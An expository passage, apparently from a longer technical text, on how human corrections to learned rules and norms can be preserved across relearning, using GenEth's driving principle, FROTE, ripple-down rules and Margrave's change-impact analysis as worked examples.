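Doctors can edit some learned models directly, though these models predict medical risk rather than state norms. *GAM Changer* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021) presents an editor for generalised additive models, which add up a separate contribution from each feature, such as age. A doctor can view each contribution as a curve and reshape it. In the paper's example, doctors smooth the predicted risk of dying from pneumonia so that it rises gradually between the ages of 81 and 87.

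As the doctor works, one panel of the editor updates the model's performance and another describes the patients whose predictions change. A third keeps a history in which doctors can record their reasons, compare versions and undo changes. An editor for learned norms would need much the same panels, but would show changed verdicts instead of changed risks.

*Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes two physicians on the research team using GAM Changer to edit models of sepsis and pneumonia risk, and reports plans to adapt the edited sepsis model for a large hospital. An early prototype had received very positive feedback in two workshops for physicians. These results show that doctors can make such edits and like having the ability, but they are weak evidence that doctors choose the right edits.

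The performance panel can be misleading when the fault is in the data, as it was with the asthma rule. A doctor who removed that pattern would probably make the model fit the hospital records less well, but safer for deciding whom to send home. Similarly, correctly repairing a norm learned from misjudged cases will lower its agreement with the old verdicts, so the team has to look at which verdicts changed and ask people whether they still stand by the original ones.

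## Learning again without losing a correction

An ethicist who finds the fault in GenEth's driving principle can fix it by hand in a few seconds by adding "harm ≥ 0" to the lane disjunct, but the fix lasts only until someone enters another case. According to Anderson and Anderson, GenEth starts again from the loosest possible principle at each new case. It works only from the stored cases, so the next run drops any condition that no case requires.

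The driving principle is a learned norm, but the figures for it below are calculated, not experimental. The experiments on keeping corrections mostly used classifiers and medical expert systems, whose rules are not norms, and access policies, which are norms people wrote by hand.

### What a seventh case repairs

Suppose the ethicist adds the example of the person in the lane as a seventh case and prefers swerving. With the scores used earlier, the principle must now reject (−2, 2, 2, 0, −4), which the lane disjunct accepts. The values follow the usual order of duties (collision, lane, autonomy, speed, harm).

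The learner has to tighten the lane disjunct so that it excludes the reversed verdict but still covers the drifting driver, whose differential is (0, 2, −2, 0, 0). Only a bound on collision or harm can do this, because the reversed verdict scores at least as high as the drifting case on the other three duties. Either "harm ≥ −3" or "collision ≥ −1" is enough. GenEth would probably choose the bound on harm, which is only one step above the lowest possible value. It chose a bound on harm after the hay-bale case, when a bound on collision would also have worked.

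The table compares these repairs with the ethicist's edit. The third column uses the earlier, milder scoring of the same situation, (0, 2, 2, 0, −2). The last column counts the combinations of differentials, out of 18,225, that the original principle accepted and the new one rejects.

| Lane disjunct | Fits all seven cases | Favoured under the milder scoring | Combinations changed |
|---|---|---|---|
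| lane ≥ 1 (original) | No | Both actions | – |
| lane ≥ 1 and harm ≥ −3 | Yes | Both actions | 450 |
| lane ≥ 1 and collision ≥ −1 | Yes | Both actions | 1,014 |
| lane ≥ 1 and harm ≥ 0 (hand edit) | Yes | Swerving | 1,520 |

Both learned repairs get the seventh case right, so an ethicist who tests only that case will think the fault is gone. But the original clash returns if someone scores the same scene a little differently. The two repairs also give different results on 924 combinations, and the cases don't determine which repair the car gets.

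### Entering the correction as cases

To keep "harm ≥ 0", the team needs a case that rules out any looser bound. Suppose a driver moves partly out of the lane to give a cyclist more room, and the automatic control would pull the car back. The ethicist prefers to leave the driver in charge. If taking control is one degree worse for the cyclist, the principle must reject the verdict (0, 2, −2, 0, −1).

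The cyclist case differs from the drifting case only in harm, by one degree, so any disjunct that accepts the drifting case and rejects the cyclist case must require harm ≥ 0. If the other disjuncts are unchanged, the cyclist case alone does everything the hand edit did, and it also gives the right result for the person in the lane under either scoring. It will have the same effect on every later run while it stays in the file.

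The drawback is that the ethicist has to find such a case by working backwards from the bound she wants to a situation that tests it. She then has to judge that situation honestly, and may discover that she doesn't want the bound after all. Each such case also fixes only one bound in one disjunct.

A later case can contradict the correction. Suppose another driver is drifting on an empty road, and pulling the car back would slightly jolt an injured passenger. The ethicist still prefers taking control. If the jolt counts as one degree of harm, the differential is again (0, 2, −2, 0, −1), but the principle must now accept it. GenEth flags the contradiction, and if both verdicts are right, the ethicist must either name a feature that separates the cases or widen the scale. She can keep the correction and make it more precise by distinguishing harm to passengers from harm to people outside the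 car, or by deciding that a jolt is much less serious than the risk to a cyclist and giving it a lower degree.

Nobody can label enough cases by hand to shift a model trained on thousands of records, so *FROTE* (Alkan, Wei and colleagues, 2022) generates them automatically. The user edits a rule that describes a classifier's behaviour, for example by lowering the minimum age for loan approval. If the user allows it, FROTE relabels existing records covered by the edited rule to agree with it. It then creates synthetic records by taking a covered record and one of its nearest neighbours under the same rule, choosing values between the two, and attaching the label that the rule prescribes. It retrains the model on the larger dataset and keeps each batch of synthetic records only if this improves a score that combines agreement with the edited rules and performance on records they don't cover.

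Alkan and colleagues tested FROTE with three kinds of classifier on eight public datasets. They simulated users' edits by altering learned rules at random, so the experiments measure whether a model follows an edit but not whether the edit was a good one. Adding synthetic records worked better than relabelling alone, especially when the original data had no records that the edited rules covered. But the average gains were small, at most about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, and varied widely from run to run.

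They also compared FROTE with Overlay, an earlier method that leaves the model unchanged and applies the edited rules as a patch. In Overlay's strict version, the edited rule decides every record it covers. On two datasets, the strict version lowered the overall score by 0.15 to 0.24, while FROTE raised it by 0.01 to 0.04. But the strict version did very poorly on records that the rules did not cover, which such a patch should not affect, so these scores are weaker evidence against patches than they seem. The more practical objection is that patches accumulate. Someone who reapplies every hand edit after each run will eventually have to maintain a second rule set on top of the learned one.

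Synthetic cases contain verdicts that no person gave, which is a bigger drawback for norms than for loan records. If 200 generated cases support a correction and one real case contradicts it, a learner that tolerates errors will probably treat the real case as noise. Alkan and colleagues found that beyond a certain point, adding records reduces overall performance more than it improves agreement with the rules. They also assume that people have already resolved any conflicts between edited rules. They suggest storing the original data, the edited rules and the new dataset for auditing. A team that learns norms would need to keep these separate so that it could withdraw the generated cases when someone changes the rule behind them.

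### Freezing a clause or forbidding a result

An engineer could instead mark the corrected lane disjunct as fixed, so that the learner can add to the principle but not change that disjunct. This takes almost no work and looks secure.

Freezing the ethicist's disjunct is not enough to preserve the correction. Suppose the team froze it and never entered the cyclist case. The frozen disjunct requires harm ≥ 0, so it does not cover the verdict on the injured passenger, and the learner adds another disjunct that does, such as "lane ≥ 1 and harm ≥ −3". (The learner also has to raise the bound in the harm disjunct from 1 to 2, because the old bound would favour the opposite verdict.) The new principle fits all the stored cases and still contains the ethicist's disjunct word for word, but under the milder scoring it again favours both hitting the person and swerving.

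The disjuncts are joined by "or", so freezing one of them protects what it accepts but not what it rejects. If a later case requires the principle to reject something that the frozen disjunct accepts, adding disjuncts cannot help, and the learner must get that case wrong or return nothing. The care-home rules are more flexible, because the learner can still make exceptions to a frozen clause that contains `not excused(X)` by adding new excuses, but this also means that freezing the clause protects very little.

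A correction can also be kept as a hard constraint on what the learner may return, instead of by preserving the text of the corrected rule. *Mutual Explanations for Cooperative Decision Making in Medicine* (Schmid and Finzel, 2020) describes an interactive ILP system for medical decision support that does this. The system explains a classification, the medical expert can correct the classification and the explanation, and the corrections constrain what is learned next. The expert can therefore reject a reason even when the answer is right, which judged cases alone don't allow. The rules in this system classify medical data and are not norms.

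A constraint can rule out much more than its author intended, though. Suppose GenEth accepted constraints and the ethicist wrote one that forbids favouring an action for being better at lane keeping if it is worse at preventing harm. An engineer might implement it as a ban on accepting any differential with lane ≥ 1 and harm ≤ −1. The speed disjunct allows harm to be one degree worse, and because a GenEth disjunct can only set lower bounds, it cannot remove that allowance only for actions that are also better at lane keeping. To satisfy the ban, it must require harm ≥ 0 in every situation, and so must the collision and autonomy disjuncts.

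The resulting principle still fits all seven cases, but it rejects 5,780 combinations that the original accepted, compared with 1,520 for the hand edit. Any difference in harm, however slight, now decides the outcome. An ethicist might want that, but the person who wrote the constraint was concerned with lanes.

When a later case contradicts a constraint, the learner keeps the constraint. A strict learner would return nothing after the verdict on the injured passenger, so the engineer would at least know that something is wrong. A learner that tolerates errors would leave the case unfitted and continue, so the engineer should have it list every case it failed to fit because of a constraint.

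### Revising the old rules instead of starting again

Theory revision starts from the current rules, including any hand edits, and changes them as little as possible. Corapi and colleagues built a learner that revises hand-written norms this way. It looks for the fewest steps that give the right result in every use case.

A correction made by hand survives every run in which undoing it would bring no benefit. With GenEth, by contrast, an unrelated case about speeding is enough to erase it. The use cases also act as regression tests, which software engineers rerun after each change to check that old behaviour still works. The drawback is that the result depends on history, because two teams with identical cases can end up with different rules if they started from different ones. An early mistake that no case contradicts will also stay.

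The size of a revision is measured by how much it changes the text of the rules, so choosing the smallest revision can undo a correction. Suppose again that nobody entered the cyclist case or the person in the lane, and that only the ethicist's edit supports "harm ≥ 0". The verdict on the injured passenger is then added. The smallest revision that fits this verdict deletes "harm ≥ 0" from the lane disjunct and adds a condition to the harm disjunct so that it no longer favours the opposite verdict. This returns the lane disjunct to "lane ≥ 1", as it was before anyone found the fault.

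If the person in the lane is on file, the learner needs a third step, which adds either "harm ≥ −3" or "collision ≥ −1" to the lane disjunct. Each option counts as one step, but they give different results for 924 combinations.

Corapi and colleagues mention that a designer can give some revisions more weight than others. A team could use this to heavily penalize deleting any condition that a person added. The learner could still delete one if the alternatives were much longer, so it would be safer to enter a case for each correction as well.

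Ripple-down rules are an extreme form of making small changes, because people only ever add exceptions. When an expert rejects a conclusion, she attaches an exception to the rule that produced it, and the system stores the case that prompted it. The exception must apply to the new case but not to the stored case behind the earlier rule. In the care home, one rule might excuse a refusal if the delay is harmless, with Carl as its stored case. When a nurse objects to the verdict on Hana, the system shows her both residents, and she has to choose a fact that is true of Hana but not of Carl. She chooses the fact that Hana has to take her painkiller before a dressing change. The exception doesn't apply to Carl, so the verdict on him cannot change.

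*Ripple down rules*, an early account of the method, describes its use in interpreting laboratory results. Building PEIRS, a hospital pathology expert system, became a minor daily task in which the expert corrected wrong interpretations as they came up, and the system went into routine use. LabWizard, a commercial system for clinical laboratories, later used the same technique. Experts wrote the formal rules in these systems to interpret test results, so the rules are neither learned nor norms. Still, this evidence suggests that people can keep correcting a rule set for a long time without an engineer's help if each correction is small and the system checks it against earlier cases.

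The method loses most of the benefits of learning. An exception applies only in the context where someone added it, so if a second rule excuses refusals for another reason, the nurse may have to make the same correction to that rule too. Nobody merges the exceptions into a shorter general rule, and exceptions to exceptions made the nested care-home rules hard to follow. A later case that contradicts a correction becomes a further exception beneath it. This is convenient, but the nurse who wrote the first exception may never learn that a colleague has overridden it. The check against stored cases also doesn't cover residents who are not on file.

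### Comparing the old and new rules

Stored cases test only situations that someone has judged, so the team needs another check before it accepts a new rule set. The driving principle shows how much the stored cases can miss.

The lane disjunct of the corrected principle requires harm ≥ 0, and there are eight stored cases: the original six, the one with the person in the lane and the one with the cyclist. The collision disjunct is still redundant for these cases, so a learner that prefers short principles would drop it on its next run, and an engineer might delete it to tidy up.

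The new principle still decides all eight cases correctly. It also does much better on the conflict check, favouring both actions for 3,339 combinations, down from 9,955. But it rejects 3,308 combinations that the old principle accepted. One comes from the earlier example of the driver heading for an empty parked car. Subtracting the values for leaving the driver in charge from those for taking control gives (3, 0, −2, 0, 0), which only the deleted collision disjunct accepted. Before the deletion, the principle favoured both actions. Now it favours only letting the crash happen, because the autonomy disjunct still applies and no remaining disjunct favours taking control.

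An edit's length does not show how large its effect will be. Changing one digit of the same principle, from "lane ≥ 1" to "lane ≥ 2", also leaves all eight cases correct but affects only 85 combinations.

Change-impact analysis finds every situation that two versions decide differently. The driving principle is small enough for a program to try every combination. For larger rule sets, *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 2005) presents Margrave, a program that compares hand-written access policies. Margrave turns each policy into a decision diagram, a network of yes/no questions about a request that ends in a result such as "permit" or "deny". It stores identical parts of the network only once, which keeps the diagram small. To compare two policies, it follows both diagrams together and labels each end point with the pair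 of results, such as "deny before, permit now".

Their main example is a university's policy on grades. Faculty may assign and view grades, and students may receive their final ones. Someone then adds teaching assistants and carelessly gives them the same rights as faculty. Margrave lists eight kinds of request that no rule covered before and that the new policy permits. Four of them involve final grades, which assistants were never supposed to touch. An administrator can spot this without having written any requirements in advance. For the corrected policy, the list contains only requests by assistants that involve internal grades.

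The administrator can also state what the change should not affect. Brown University's *The impact of adding TAs*, a tutorial for Margrave, checks that no decision about final grades has changed. People can often write such a property even if they could not specify the whole policy, because they know what the edit was for. In the cyclist case, the ethicist could require that results change only where one action is better at lane keeping and worse at preventing harm. All 1,520 combinations that the hand edit changes meet this requirement. If the next run also dropped the collision disjunct, the parked-car case would violate it.

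Even large policies can be compared quickly. Fisler and colleagues tested Margrave on the policy of a real system for managing conference papers, which has 50 yes/no attributes and therefore over a quadrillion possible combinations. Loading the policy took about two seconds, and comparing two versions took two milliseconds. However, they warn that comparing policies written as full logic programs may be as hard as comparing ordinary software. Learned rules with a fixed list of conditions should be manageable. For rules that count refusals, measure hours or refer back to themselves, the engineer may have to limit the values or compare the versions on a large sample. As with the round-trip check on paraphrases, the comparison has to include the background definitions.

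Margrave's raw output is a table of ones and zeros, which Fisler and colleagues admit is not ready for end users. *Automated Test Generation for Access Control Policies via Change-Impact Analysis* (Martin and Xie, 2007) uses this kind of comparison to generate test requests, since writing tests by hand is tedious and often leaves behaviour untested. A team working on norms could similarly show its ethicist a concrete situation from each group of changes.

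After each run, the team could then proceed as follows:

1. The engineer replays every stored case, including those that record earlier corrections, and rejects the new rules if any verdict has changed without an explanation.
2. The engineer repeats the conflict and insufficiency checks and compares the findings with those from the last run. A conflict that has disappeared needs an explanation as much as a new one does.
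3. A program lists the situations that the old and new rules decide differently, grouped by the clause responsible and by the direction of the change.
4. The engineer tests the list against what the ethicist said the correction should leave alone.
5. The ethicist and the operator judge at least one situation from every group, without being told which verdict is the new one.
6. The team stores those judgments as cases, whether or not it accepts the new rules.

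Step 5 takes the most time, and how long it takes depends on the number of groups rather than the number of situations. The 3,308 changes from dropping the collision disjunct have a single cause, so a few well-chosen examples could reveal the problem. Step 6 makes the next run safer. If the ethicist judges that the car should brake for the parked vehicle, the principle has to reject (−3, 0, 2, 0, 0). The autonomy disjunct accepts those values, so the learner must tighten that disjunct. The collision disjunct is then no longer redundant, because no other disjunct covers the preferred action, and a learner that favors short principles would be less likely to drop it.
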